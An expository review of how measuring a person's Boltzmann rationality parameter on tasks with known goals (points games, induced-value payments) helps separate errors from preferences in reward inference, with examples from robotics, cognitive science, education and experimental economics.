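# Calibrating rationality parameters on tasks with known goals before inferring rewards

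## How a task with a known goal separates a person's errors from their aims

Reward inference is the attempt to work out what a person wants from what they do. It produces a reward function, which scores outcomes or actions by how much the person wants them. The evidence can be, for example, a demonstration, in which the person performs the task; a comparison, in which they choose the better of two behaviors; or an e-stop, in which they halt a robot partway through its plan. Computer scientists call inference from demonstrations inverse reinforcement learning because it reverses reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and searches for good behavior. Economists developed much the same mathematics under the name dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest application of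 inverse reinforcement learning they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate what travelers care about in a route.

People make mistakes, which makes it harder to infer their aims from their behavior. A driver who takes the slow road past the lake may enjoy the lake, or may have missed the turn. A system that learns from the driver has to assume how reliably the driver pursues a goal, and researchers have mostly chosen that assumption by hand. According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most current Bayesian methods, which keep a probability for each candidate reward function, still need the designer to supply a number for the person's reliability. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the commonly used model sets this number to 1.

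An experimenter can measure a person's rationality parameter by giving them a calibration task, setting and explaining its goal, and counting their errors. Because the goal is known, the experimenter can treat a bad choice as an error rather than a sign of unusual tastes. The experimenter then applies the measurement to a target task, where the person's goal is unknown.

### The Boltzmann choice model

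Most of this work starts from one formula. Suppose a person faces a set of options, and option c has reward r(c). Under the Boltzmann choice model, the person picks c with probability

P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ on offer. With two options, A and B, this reduces to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [r(A) − r(B)])).

The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and when β is very large the person almost always picks the best option. In between, errors become less likely as the gap between the options grows. With β = 1, a person picks the better of two options 73% of the time when it is better by one point, and 95% of the time when it is better by three. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the formula is known in economics as the multinomial logit model and, for pairs, in statistics as the Bradley–Terry model.

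The same formula covers the other kinds of feedback. For a demonstration, it applies at every step, with an action's value in place of its reward. The value is the immediate reward plus the reward the person can expect afterwards. The probability of the whole demonstration is the product of the probabilities of its steps. For an e-stop, the options are the moments when the person could have pressed the button. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) write all three types of feedback this way in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*.

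The Boltzmann formula follows if each option's reward is added to a random disturbance from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and the person picks the option with the highest total. Rawat and Rust write the spread of the disturbances as σ, so β is 1/σ. In economists' models, the disturbances stand for things that the person sees and cares about but the observer cannot see, so the person never errs. Roboticists tend to treat the disturbances as slips, and calibration depends on this interpretation. If the scatter in someone's driving comes from private feelings about lakes, a β measured on a points game without lakes has no bearing on it.

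### Careless people with strong preferences

Rearranging the two-option formula shows what choices can reveal:

ln[P(A) / P(B)] = β × [r(A) − r(B)].

An observer can estimate the left side, the log odds, by counting choices, but counting can't separate the two factors on the right, β and the difference in reward. Suppose someone picks A over B 70% of the time, so the log odds are ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. This fits a person with β = 0.85 for whom A is better by one point. It fits equally well a very careful person (β = 8.5) for whom A is better by a tenth of a point, or a very careless one (β = 0.085) for whom A is better by ten points. More choices of the same kind would make the 0.85 estimate more precise but leave its two factors as uncertain as before. Kaufmann and colleagues report that nobody can identify β without a calibration reward.

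Adding people helps only a little. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) study several annotators who share one reward function but differ in reliability. They prove that if the annotators' comparisons overlap enough, the data determine how reliable each annotator is relative to the others. The common scale remains undetermined, because doubling every reward and halving every β leaves the predicted answers unchanged.

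There is a respectable argument that the missing scale does not matter. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that multiplying a reward function by a positive constant leaves its ranking of policies unchanged, a policy being a rule for what to do in each situation. An observer who assumes the wrong β will infer rewards that are all too large or all too small by the same factor, but will still know which policy the person likes best. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) states that the Boltzmann model is robust to any error in β. The same paper finds that a wide class of models tolerates no error in the discount rate (how far the person marks down later rewards) or in the assumed workings of the environment. On these results, measuring β seems unnecessary.

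But Skalse and Abate's framework describes an observer with unlimited data, and the argument also needs a single source of feedback and a question that a ranking alone can answer. If any of these conditions fails, β matters again. Suppose an observer with limited data thinks it equally likely that A is better than B by one point and that B is better by one point, then sees the person pick A once. The odds in favor of A become e^β to 1, which is about 2.7 to 1 if β = 1 and 148 to 1 if β = 5. If the pick was a slip, an observer who assumed β = 5 will need a lot of contrary evidence to recover. This fits the simulations in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where assuming a β somewhat below the true one worked best when there were few demonstrations. An observer who combines demonstrations from a clumsy joystick with answers to easy comparisons also needs a β for each source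 to weight them. And many practical questions involve giving something up to get A, which requires knowing how much better A is, in the same units as what is given up.

### Any behavior fits any reward

So far the only unknown about the person has been a single number, β. But people's errors are often systematic. They put things off, misjudge odds and look only a few steps ahead. To allow for every such pattern, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, replace β with a planner, which is any function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. A person is then a pair (p, R), a planner and a reward function, and the observer sees only the resulting policy π = p(R). Armstrong and Mindermann assume, in the observer's favor, that π is known perfectly, so further observation would add nothing.

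Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. For example, a man who walks to the refrigerator every evening might walk there no matter what he wanted, so his walking doesn't rule out any reward function. Regret is the reward lost, by the person's true standard, when someone acts on the inferred reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the observer cannot rule out a regret at least half as large as the worst possible.

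Armstrong and Mindermann spend most of their paper arguing that a preference for simpler explanations would not rule out silly ones like the refrigerator planner. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together, and they find that silly explanations are among the shortest. One combines a planner that picks whatever gives the most immediate reward with a reward function that gives 1 for doing exactly what the person did. Given a description of the behavior, this takes only a few more lines of code. Rawat and Rust give a similar example, in which setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of its observed probability makes the model fit the data perfectly, though it is generally wrong about the true reward. A realistic account of human biases takes many lines because it has to record how strong each bias is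 and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that this last part of their case is mostly qualitative, but their theorem does not depend on it.

Any explanation (p, R) of someone's behavior has a more troubling alternative, which reverses the reward function and replaces the planner with one that reverses whatever reward function it receives before planning. The two reversals cancel, so the behavior is the same. A person who perfectly maximizes R is therefore indistinguishable from one who perfectly *minimizes* −R, and the second description is hardly longer than the first. An assistant that settled on −R and maximized it would do the worst thing possible by the person's own standards. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) shows that watching the person on many tasks does not resolve the ambiguity, even if the person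 plans in the same way on all of them, because the minimizer of −R matches on every task. The problem also appeared when Hosseini and colleagues simulated three reliable annotators and one who answered at random, letting β take negative values to catch annotators who answer backwards. When the fitting procedure started from large random rewards, only 18% of runs ended with the correct sign on the reward.

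Tasks with a known goal can rule out both alternatives, at least for those tasks. Suppose an experimenter tells a person to collect red tokens, then tells the same person to collect blue ones. If the person's behavior changes, they don't act the same way whatever the goal. If they mostly collect the tokens that score, they aren't trying to minimize their score. The remaining question is how many scoring tokens they missed, and why.

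Calibration does not refute the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about the planner or the reward function that no observation of behavior can supply, and calibration makes two. It assumes that a person who has been told to collect red tokens is trying to collect them, and that the person uses the same planner on the token task and the target task. Somebody could maximize reward in the laboratory and minimize it at home, and the calibration data would not reveal the change. Shah and colleagues call the second assumption strong even for similar tasks, and they expect people's biases to differ between tasks because people use rules of thumb specific to each. Still, an experimenter can argue for both assumptions and partly check them, which is much harder to do for a blanket assumption that people are roughly rational.

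Some tasks outside the lab also have a known goal. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and colleagues on professional tennis, where we can reasonably assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. Given this reward and some restrictions on the form of the servers' beliefs, researchers can infer what servers believe about their chances from where they choose to serve.

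### Measure first, infer second

Ghosal and colleagues give the two-stage design in its simplest form, with β as the only thing to measure. It runs as follows.

1. The experimenter picks a calibration reward function r′ and explains it to the person, for instance by giving the points for each colored square on a grid.
2. The person gives feedback under r′: demonstrations, comparisons or e-stops.
3. The experimenter finds the β that makes those choices most probable. This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, written β̂.
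4. The experimenter freezes β̂, which means that nothing learned later may change it.
5. The person gives feedback on the target task, and the system looks for the reward function that best explains it, with β̂ in the formula. In the Bayesian version each candidate r receives a probability proportional to P(choices | r, β̂) × P(r), where P(r) is how plausible r was beforehand.

In step 3 the quantity to maximize is, for each choice c,

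β × r′(c) − ln Σ exp(β × r′(c′)).

β is the only unknown in this expression. Setting the expression's slope to zero shows that β̂ is the value at which the average reward the formula predicts equals the average reward the person earned. If the person makes no errors, no finite β satisfies this condition and the estimate goes to infinity, so the calibration task has to be hard enough for people to get some of it wrong.

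The frozen object can be an entire planner rather than a single number. Shah and colleagues train a neural network planner on tasks with known rewards, freeze it, and then search for the rewards that make its output match the person's behavior on the remaining tasks.

### When one fit has to do both jobs

The main alternative is joint estimation, which fits the reward function and β together on the same data, so the person doesn't have to do a calibration task. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure favors simplicity over practicality, and that one could fit β to feedback about an unknown reward by averaging over the possible rewards. Joint estimation needs a convention to set the scale, because the data determine only the product of β and the reward. The fitting can also be difficult. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous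 Human Feedback* (2025) lets reliability vary with the context, and the function it minimizes may have more than one local minimum, which makes the search harder.

A deeper problem arises when no available reward function is right. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who keeps pushing a robot arm down because cups should stay near the table. The robot's candidate reward functions do not include distance from the table, so the pushes don't look sensible under any of them, and the joint estimate of β is low for all of them.

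An invented example shows how strongly a wrong reward function can lower the estimate of β. Suppose the robot's only candidate reward function gives one point to the shorter of two paths. In 100 comparisons, the shorter path also keeps the cup low, and the person picks it 80 times. In another 100, the shorter path lifts the cup high, and the person picks it 20 times. The person consistently favors keeping the cup low, but chooses the shorter path in only 100 of the 200 comparisons, so the best-fitting β is exactly zero. Fit is usually measured by the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to all the choices together. Values nearer zero are better. The log-likelihood is −183 at β = 1.39, which is how careful the person really is, and −139 at β = 0. The fit is therefore much better when the robot models the person as choosing at random.

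Hosseini and colleagues find the same mechanism in the fitting procedure. At each step, the update to an annotator's β depends on whether the annotator's answers agree with the current estimate of the reward function. If the answers are unrelated to that estimate, the updates push β toward zero on average, regardless of whether the annotator or the estimate is wrong.

Bobu and colleagues read β as the robot's confidence that it understands the situation, so the robot learns less from the person's input when β is low. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), the robot also asks the person to teach it a missing feature when the estimate of β drops below a threshold. Both methods are sensible engineering, but they assume that the person is fairly competent. Either a poor reward model or a careless person can produce a low β, and a joint fit cannot distinguish between them. Bobu and colleagues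 also acknowledge the converse error, in which the robot may explain an input tolerably well with the candidates it has and so mistake a missing feature for slight noise.

Calibration can tell the two causes apart because the reward function on the calibration task is right by construction. If the person in the cup example had scored β̂ = 1.39 on a points game, the robot could expect a log-likelihood of about −100 for 200 such choices, and the actual −183 would show that the candidate reward function was missing something. This works only if the candidates have a fixed size, here one point. If the fit can also shrink the point, it will shrink it to zero, and the log-likelihood will be −139 again. Freezing β keeps the robot from attributing the misfit to carelessness, but in this case the robot will attribute it to indifference to short paths.

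### A worked example

Suppose the calibration task offers pairs of options in which one is always worth one point more than the other, and the person picks the better one 80 times out of 100. Then β̂ = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39 per point. Its standard error is 1/√(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.25.

On the target task, the person picks A over B 70% of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.85. Dividing by the frozen β̂ of 1.39 gives a gap of about 0.61 points. A researcher who skipped the calibration and assumed β = 1 would have inferred a gap of 0.85 points. Both estimates imply that the person prefers A, but if providing A instead of B has a downside equivalent to 0.75 points, A is worth providing only under the larger estimate.

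A hundred calibration choices give only a rough estimate of β, with a 95% range of about 0.90 to 1.88. Even if the 70% were exact, the gap could lie anywhere from 0.45 to 0.95 points, which includes the uncalibrated answer of 0.85. Halving the standard error would take four times as many choices.

More trials reduce sampling error, but not error from the assumptions behind the 0.61. The first assumption is that the person adopted the assigned goal. Ghosal and colleagues say their experiments assume that one can "incept" a reward function into somebody's head. A participant who follows the points without error in 60 trials and chooses whichever picture looks nicer in the other 40 will also get about 80 right. The resulting β̂ of 1.39 would then describe a mixture of trials with perfect attention to the points and trials with none. If a participant ignores the points altogether, β̂ falls to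 around zero, and dividing by it makes even a very mild preference on the target task look enormous.

The choice model must also have the right form. Testing this takes several gap sizes, because any rising curve can be made to pass through one point. At β = 1.39, the Boltzmann formula predicts 67% correct for a half-point gap, 80% for one point and 94% for two, whereas the distracted participant would score 80% on all three. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a model that allows for some of this by assuming that the person follows the Boltzmann formula 90% of the time and otherwise answers at random. Systematic errors are harder to accommodate. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a short-sighted walker on a grid who heads for a poor reward nearby because the better one is too many steps away to notice. An observer who assumes the walker is Boltzmann-rational will conclude that the nearby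 reward is almost as good as the distant one. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues more generally that a model that cannot explain behavior when the reward is known cannot recover the reward when it is unknown. Calibration data can expose such a failure before anyone relies on the model.

The target task has no points, so a gap of 0.61 points means that the person cares about getting A over B as much as about 0.61 of a calibration point. That is informative only if a calibration point had a definite value to the person. If the experimenter had paid a dollar a point instead of a cent, the participant might have taken more care, β̂ would have been higher, and the same 70% would have translated into fewer, more valuable points. The default of β = 1 is worse, because it isn't tied to any unit. If the game were rescaled so that the better option won by 100 points, β = 1 would describe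 someone who practically never errs.

Finally, β has to be the same on both tasks. Suppose the target task is more tiring or less familiar, and the person's true β there is half the calibrated one, about 0.69. Then the real gap is 0.85/0.69 ≈ 1.22 points, twice what the researcher inferred. A robot that declined to give up 0.75 points for A would leave the person with 0.47 points of regret. The researcher could not detect the mistake from the target choices, because both combinations of β and gap predict 70%. The old confound returns because β was frozen at the wrong value. A researcher who assumed β = 1 without measuring anything would have inferred a gap of 0.85, which is closer to the truth. In this example, that guess becomes more accurate than the measurement once β falls by about a sixth between the two tasks.

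## Inverse planning in cognitive science

Psychologists also use the Boltzmann choice model, mostly to explain how people infer what someone else is trying to do. Someone watching a colleague cross the office can often tell that she wants coffee long before she reaches the machine. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that observers do this by inverse planning. The observer considers each goal the colleague might have, estimates how probable her steps would be if she were pursuing that goal a little unreliably, and favors the goals that make her steps probable. This is the same Bayesian calculation used to infer rewards, with a short list of goals in place of the candidate reward functions. β sets how often the observer expects her to stray from the best route.

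In the mazes that Baker and colleagues use, each straight step costs 1 and each diagonal step about 1.41 until the agent reaches its goal, so the best plan is the shortest path. Suppose the agent has two possible moves and chooses the one that is one unit better under goal A but one unit worse under goal B. That choice multiplies the odds of A over B by e^β. An observer who assumes β = 0.5 therefore needs four such moves to learn as much as one who assumes β = 2 learns from a single move.

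The routes an agent doesn't take are also evidence about its goal. An agent that walks around a solid wall could be going to either of two goals behind it. If the wall has a gap and the agent still walks around, the goal just behind the gap becomes less likely, because an agent going there would have gone through the gap.

### Guessing where an alien is going

In the first experiment, 16 participants from MIT watched animations of a dot moving around a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high, with a wall and three marked goals. Baker and colleagues told them that each dot was an intelligent alien moving toward a goal. Each of the 99 animations stopped partway, and participants then picked the most likely goal and rated the other two relative to it.

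Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings with the predictions of four models. In the first, the alien has a single fixed goal. In the second, it may switch goals after any move, with probability γ. In the third, it may have a subgoal on the way to its final goal. The fourth is a rule of thumb based only on the latest move. The goal-switching model fitted best, with β = 2.0, γ = 0.25 and a correlation of 0.98 with the ratings. The rule of thumb came close, at 0.97, because the two models make similar predictions for most of the animations. Their predictions differ when the latest move fits two goals equally well but an earlier detour favors one of them. In those cases, the participants took the detour into account, as the goal-switching model predicts.

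The table gives each model's best-fitting β for this experiment and the two that followed, with the model's correlation with the participants' ratings in parentheses.

| Model of the alien's goals | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.5 (0.83) | 0.5 (0.58) | poor fit |
| Goals that can switch | 2.0 (0.98) | 0.5 (0.95) | poor fit |
| A possible subgoal | 2.5 (0.94) | 1.0 (0.59) | 5.0 (0.97) |
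| Latest move only | 2.5 (0.97) | 2.5 (0.92) | poor fit |

The first column shows how much β depends on the rest of the model. The ratings are the same in every row, but β is 0.5 if the alien can have only one goal and at least 2.0 otherwise. A model with one fixed goal can explain a detour only as noise, so its β has to be low. Similarly, the robot in the work by Bobu and colleagues inferred a low β because it had no concept of distance from the table.

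### The noise observers expect

Baker and colleagues scripted the paths in this experiment instead of recording people finding their way through a maze. They chose a goal for each alien, decided whether it would go around the wall or through the gap, and then chose β to match the participants' ratings. The value of 2.0 therefore measures how erratic the participants expected an alien to be. It does not estimate how often people take a wrong turn on the way to their own goals, and a robot designer who used it for that purpose would be relying on the participants' intuitions about how agents behave.

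In Experiment 2, another 16 participants saw the same paths, but they watched each path to its end and then judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. Baker and colleagues refitted the parameters, and the goal-switching model now did best with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.65. When one of two moves is better by one unit, an agent takes it 88% of the time at β = 2.0 but only 62% of the time at β = 0.5. The lower β does not mean that the aliens' movements had become noisier, since the paths were the same.

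Baker and colleagues suggest two reasons for the drop. The new instructions mentioned that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go, which may have led participants to expect more erratic behavior. Judging a past moment may also have been harder, which would have made participants less sure of their answers. Unsure participants spread their ratings more evenly over the three goals, and a lower β reproduces that spread whatever they think of the alien's competence. A β fitted to ratings is therefore an imperfect measure even of what observers expect, because it also reflects their uncertainty about their own answers.

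In Experiment 3, 23 participants watched up to four complete journeys by one alien and then rated which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. If the alien kept passing through the same out-of-the-way square, participants came to expect it to go there again. The subgoal model fit these judgments best, with a third set of parameter values (β = 5.0 and a subgoal parameter of 0.6). Baker and colleagues attribute the higher β to the less noisy paths in this experiment.

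Baker and colleagues could probably have kept the subgoal model's parameter values from Experiment 1 in Experiment 3 with little effect on its performance, though nobody tested this. They report that the model did very well in Experiment 3 at any β of 2.0 or more, provided the subgoal parameter was no higher than 0.95. The values that suited it in Experiment 1, 2.5 and 0.5, fall inside that range. Some later work does reuse fitted parameters across experiments. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026) tests models of which objects people keep in mind when they plan. It fits two of the models' parameters to people's recall in one experiment and reuses them unchanged to make predictions for the next.

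Observers' expectations might still match real behavior fairly well, since people have spent their lives watching each other. Baker and colleagues think that people may both move and interpret movement near-optimally in simple navigation. They also consider that people's model of each other may be simpler than the truth, like their model of how objects fall and roll. They propose measuring how observers themselves plan in a given setting, which is a calibration task, and then testing whether a model built from those measurements predicts how the same observers interpret others.

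### Allowing for one agent's habits

Observers can also adjust their expectations to an individual. Baker and colleagues tried to prevent this in Experiment 3 by telling participants that each new alien might differ from the last and that they should ignore what they had learned about earlier ones. Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger (2020) studied this adjustment in *Beyond rationality*. They note that people's moods and quirks affect how they move, so hardly anyone takes the most efficient path. If observers compared every movement with that path, they would keep mistaking mannerisms for signs of a goal.

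Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger found in their first experiment that people quickly learn an agent's peculiar movements and discount them when interpreting what it does. In the second, participants explained movements in their own words. Whether they attributed a superfluous movement to a goal depended on how efficient it was for that agent, not on how efficient the path was objectively. For example, a skip in the middle of a walk needs explaining if the walker usually strides, but not if she skips everywhere.

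The learning in the first experiment resembles calibration because people learn how an agent errs and then use that knowledge to infer its goals. The resemblance is closer if the observers knew the agent's goal while they were learning, since they could then tell directly which movements were superfluous. If they did not know the goal, they had to separate habits from goals using the same movements, which is joint estimation. Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger published the work as a one-paragraph abstract and do not say there whether the observers knew the goal. The study concerns how people judge an agent and does not measure the errors people make when pursuing a goal.

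### Locking yourself out

A skip or a detour can pass for noise in someone's actions, but locking yourself out of the house is harder to describe that way. You may pick up your bag, step outside and pull the door shut exactly as you intended, but your plan left out the keys. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, argue that the usual Boltzmann model cannot represent such mistakes. It computes the value of every situation the agent could reach, all the way to the goal, and adds noise only when the agent picks an action, so the modeled agent has full foresight but sometimes picks the wrong action.

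In their alternative, the agent can make errors in three places. At each step, it has a small probability of confusing its goal with a similar one, such as a misspelling of the word it means to write. It plans only a limited and variable distance ahead, using a search that does not always examine the most promising option first, and plans again when it reaches the end of its partial plan. It also sometimes carries out an action it did not intend. Alanqary and colleagues took the limited planner from *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) and added the goal and action errors.

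Alanqary and colleagues tested the model against people's judgments in two settings. In the first, 20 participants, two of whom were excluded from the analysis, watched an agent try to collect one of three gems in a maze with locked doors, where each key worked only once. They were paid for accurate guesses. In one animation, the agent uses a key to open the first of two doors in front of the red gem, without first collecting the other keys, and gets stuck at the second. Participants recognized that the agent wanted the red gem as soon as the first door opened, even though they could see it would never get there. The Boltzmann model instead shifted probability to the yellow gem, which the agent could still reach, because an agent that foresaw everything would be unlikely to waste the key if it wanted the red one.

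In the second setting, the agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When it stacked "paer", participants inferred that it was trying to spell "pear", while the Boltzmann model assigned a higher probability to "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". The full model's correlation with the participants' judgments was 0.87 in the first setting and 0.86 in the second.

The Boltzmann model did slightly better than the full model when the gem-collecting agent only took a few false steps. In the blocks task, it also matched people's judgments well when the agent planned badly, which surprised Alanqary and colleagues. They think this happened because those planning mistakes took only one or two moves to undo, so they looked much like slips. Action noise therefore seems to be a tolerable approximation for brief, reversible mistakes, but a bad one for mistakes that put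 the goal out of reach. The experiments don't show how common either kind is in ordinary life, because the researchers scripted the mistakes.

The fitted parameters are evidence about whether a β measured on one task would hold on another. For the Boltzmann model, the best β was 0.125 on the gems task and 2.0 on the blocks task, although a move cost 1 in both. An agent with β = 0.125 is close to random, picking the better of two moves 53% of the time when it is better by one unit. The model needs an agent this error-prone because it has to explain a wasted key as a slip. Since 0.125 was also the lowest value that Alanqary and colleagues tried, the true optimum may be lower.

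The full model's parameters looked more stable. The two settings for planning distance and the 5% rate of unintended actions were the same in both tasks, and only the randomness of the search changed, from 0.5 to 0.02. This suggests that the parameters of a more realistic planner transfer better between tasks than β does, but only weakly, because Alanqary and colleagues tried just two values for each planning setting and three for the action error rate. All three would match by chance one time in twelve. The researchers also fitted these parameters to judgments of scripted behavior, so they too describe what observers expect.

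### When the learner's goal is known

To measure the errors of people pursuing goals, researchers have to watch people pursue them. Teachers do this all the time. A teacher who sets an equation to solve knows what the student is trying to do, and reads the student's steps for signs of misunderstanding. Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths, in *Inferring learners' knowledge from observed actions*, turn this into a form of inverse planning in which the goal is known and the unknown is what the learner believes about how actions work. They write the learner's choices with the Boltzmann formula and compute

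P(beliefs | actions) ∝ P(actions | beliefs, goal) × P(beliefs).

The model treats a learner who reliably presses the wrong button as having a false belief about the button, and it can identify which false belief best explains the presses.

In their laboratory test, 25 participants learned to fly a spaceship with unlabeled controls. Each button moved the ship a fixed distance, either usually in the same direction or in a random one. Participants alternated between trying out buttons and planning flights, for which they entered a sequence of presses to take the ship to an assigned destination. Each participant planned six flights and used menus to state what they thought each button did. Rafferty and colleagues compared these statements with the beliefs that were most probable under the model given only the presses, and the two matched in 73% of flight plans. When the presses fitted several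 beliefs equally well, the model tended to spread its probability over all of them.

The same three researchers followed this with a fuller paper, *Inferring learners' knowledge from their actions* (2015). It reports two laboratory experiments in a simple environment, in which the model inferred people's beliefs roughly as accurately as human observers did. The paper also uses the model to give learners feedback as they work. According to Rafferty's dissertation, *Applying Probabilistic Models for Knowledge Diagnosis and Educational Game Design*, feedback of this kind made learning more efficient.

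Outside the laboratory, Rafferty and colleagues applied the method to 127 students playing a game about cell biology, in which a microbe needs the right numbers of mitochondria and chloroplasts to survive. They inferred from each student's purchases what numbers the student thought ideal, and these estimates predicted scores on a later test. Rafferty and Griffiths (2014), in *Diagnosing Algebra Understanding via Inverse Planning*, extended the approach to algebra, using each step of a student's solution to an equation.

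These studies have the known goals that calibration requires, but they do not measure β. In the spaceship study, Rafferty and colleagues call β a "noise parameter" but do not report its value or how they chose it. The choice matters because a wrong button press can come from a false belief or from a slip. Suppose, as an invented example, that one learner in ten has two buttons mixed up, that pressing the right one is worth one point more, and that a learner presses the wrong one. At β = 1, learners who know the buttons slip 27% of the time, so the probability that this learner has them mixed up is only 23%. At β = 3, they slip 5% of the time, and the probability rises to 69%. The choice of β would therefore determine whether a tutor stops to correct a misconception or lets the error pass.

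The spaceship experiment could have settled the matter by fitting β to the participants' button presses. The experimenters had assigned the destination and the participants had stated what they thought the buttons did, so β was the only unknown in the formula for their presses. The fitted value would have measured how noisily people pursue a known goal under known beliefs, which is cleaner than most calibration data. When experimenters assign a goal but do not ask about beliefs, mistakes caused by misunderstanding the task affect the estimate of β as if they were carelessness.

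### Fitting the limits of planning

More recent work keeps the goal fixed and tries to measure how people plan toward it. Much of it uses the Mouselab-MDP task, in which a participant chooses a path through a branching tree whose rewards are hidden. The participant can pay a fee to reveal the reward at a point in the tree by clicking on it, so the clicks record what the participant considered before choosing. The experimenter sets both the rewards and the fee.

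Felso, in a dissertation at the University of Tübingen, uses this task to infer how burdensome each participant finds planning, including the added burden of looking further ahead. The method is Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, but the unknown reward is this burden, which one of the experiments manipulates. A model that included it explained people's planning better than simpler models did. A participant who misses a reward three steps away because looking for it was too much trouble gets a lower score in the experiment, but may have chosen well given how burdensome they find planning. Whether a system should treat the missed reward as a mistake depends on whether it counts avoiding that effort among the person's goals.

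*Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words* (2026) likewise fixes the model of the task and infers each person's action and effort parameters from their choices and how their responses unfold. Two other recent methods take the reward as known but have been tried mainly on simulated agents. They offer lessons about how to design calibration tasks.

Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, ask which version of the Mouselab task best reveals how far ahead an agent plans and how much it can hold in memory. They score each candidate tree by its expected information gain,

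EIG = H(θ) − E[H(θ | data)],

where θ stands for the agent's planning distance and memory, and H measures how uncertain the experimenter is about them. A good tree is one that leaves little uncertainty once the data are in. A task in which the best first step also leads to the best final outcome would score badly, because short-sighted and far-sighted people would behave alike in it. Dubey and colleagues found that no single tree was best for every purpose. There is some evidence from human players that choosing the task this way pays off. In *Applying Probabilistic Models for Knowledge Diagnosis and Educational Game Design*, the predicted information from different versions of a concept-learning game correlated with the information that players' behavior provided, and the best versions gave up to twice as much as an uninformed design.

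Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, study biases in an agent's attention. Their simulated driver earns 100 points for reaching its destination, and loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car. Ice carries no penalty but can make the car slide into something. The driver plans with a simplified picture of the road, including an object only if it seems worth the mental effort, and a bias makes it more or less likely to include objects of a given type. A driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice crosses the first of two icy patches, and a driver with a strong bias crosses both.

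Across 1,000 simulated drivers, with 125 drives from each, Banerjee and colleagues recovered a bias about cones more accurately than one about parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that a driver inclined to overlook parked cars will usually attend to them anyway, and the bias has little effect on its driving. In calibration, an experimenter who raises the stakes to make participants take a task seriously may therefore hide biases that will affect them when the stakes are lower.

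Freezing a planning parameter also assumes that the person has one stable value to measure. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) drops that assumption and infers the reward together with how far ahead the person plans, which can differ between situations. Its estimates of foresight were associated with people's individual traits, so they reflect the person as well as the situation. But if foresight varies a lot within one task, an average measured on that task may be wrong for many of the decisions in it, even before anyone applies that average to another task.

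## Experimental economics: errors measured where the right answer is known

Experimental economists pay participants cash because telling people to collect points does not make them care about points. Smith developed this method in seminars at Purdue University between 1964 and 1967, and called it induced value in *Experimental economics* (1976). A participant who plays a buyer receives a payment schedule, R(q), which gives the amount the experimenter will pay for q units of an otherwise worthless commodity. Suppose the schedule pays $5 for the first unit, $3.50 for the second and $2 for the third. If units sell for $3, the buyer should stop at two, because buying a third loses a dollar, whatever the buyer thinks of the commodity. In a later chapter, Smith compares such a commodity to Chrysler stock, which investors would have no reason to buy if it carried no claim on the company's earnings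 and assets.

In the Boltzmann choice model, the payment schedule supplies the calibration reward r′, so the fitted β is measured per dollar. Dollars give the calibration task a more definite unit than points do.

The schedule fixes a participant's objective only under certain conditions. Participants must want more money, however much they have already earned. Their earnings must depend on their choices, so a flat fee for showing up is not enough. The earnings must also be large enough to outweigh boredom, mental effort and the pleasure of winning. Participants must not care much about what the others earn, so experimenters often keep each person's schedule private. Finally, participants must understand how their choices turn into money, which is the condition economists have had the most trouble with.

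### Pricing a card worth two dollars

Economists often use the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) mechanism to find out what an object is worth to its owner. The owner names the lowest price they would accept, and the experimenter draws a price at random. If the drawn price is at least as high as the owner's price, the owner sells at the drawn price. Otherwise the owner keeps the object.

Under this rule, the owner does best by naming the object's true value. For example, an experimenter might promise to redeem a card for $2. An owner who asks for $3 keeps the card when the draw is $2.50, missing out on 50 cents. An owner who asks for $1.50 sells when the draw is $1.70, losing 30 cents. Asking for $2 avoids both losses.

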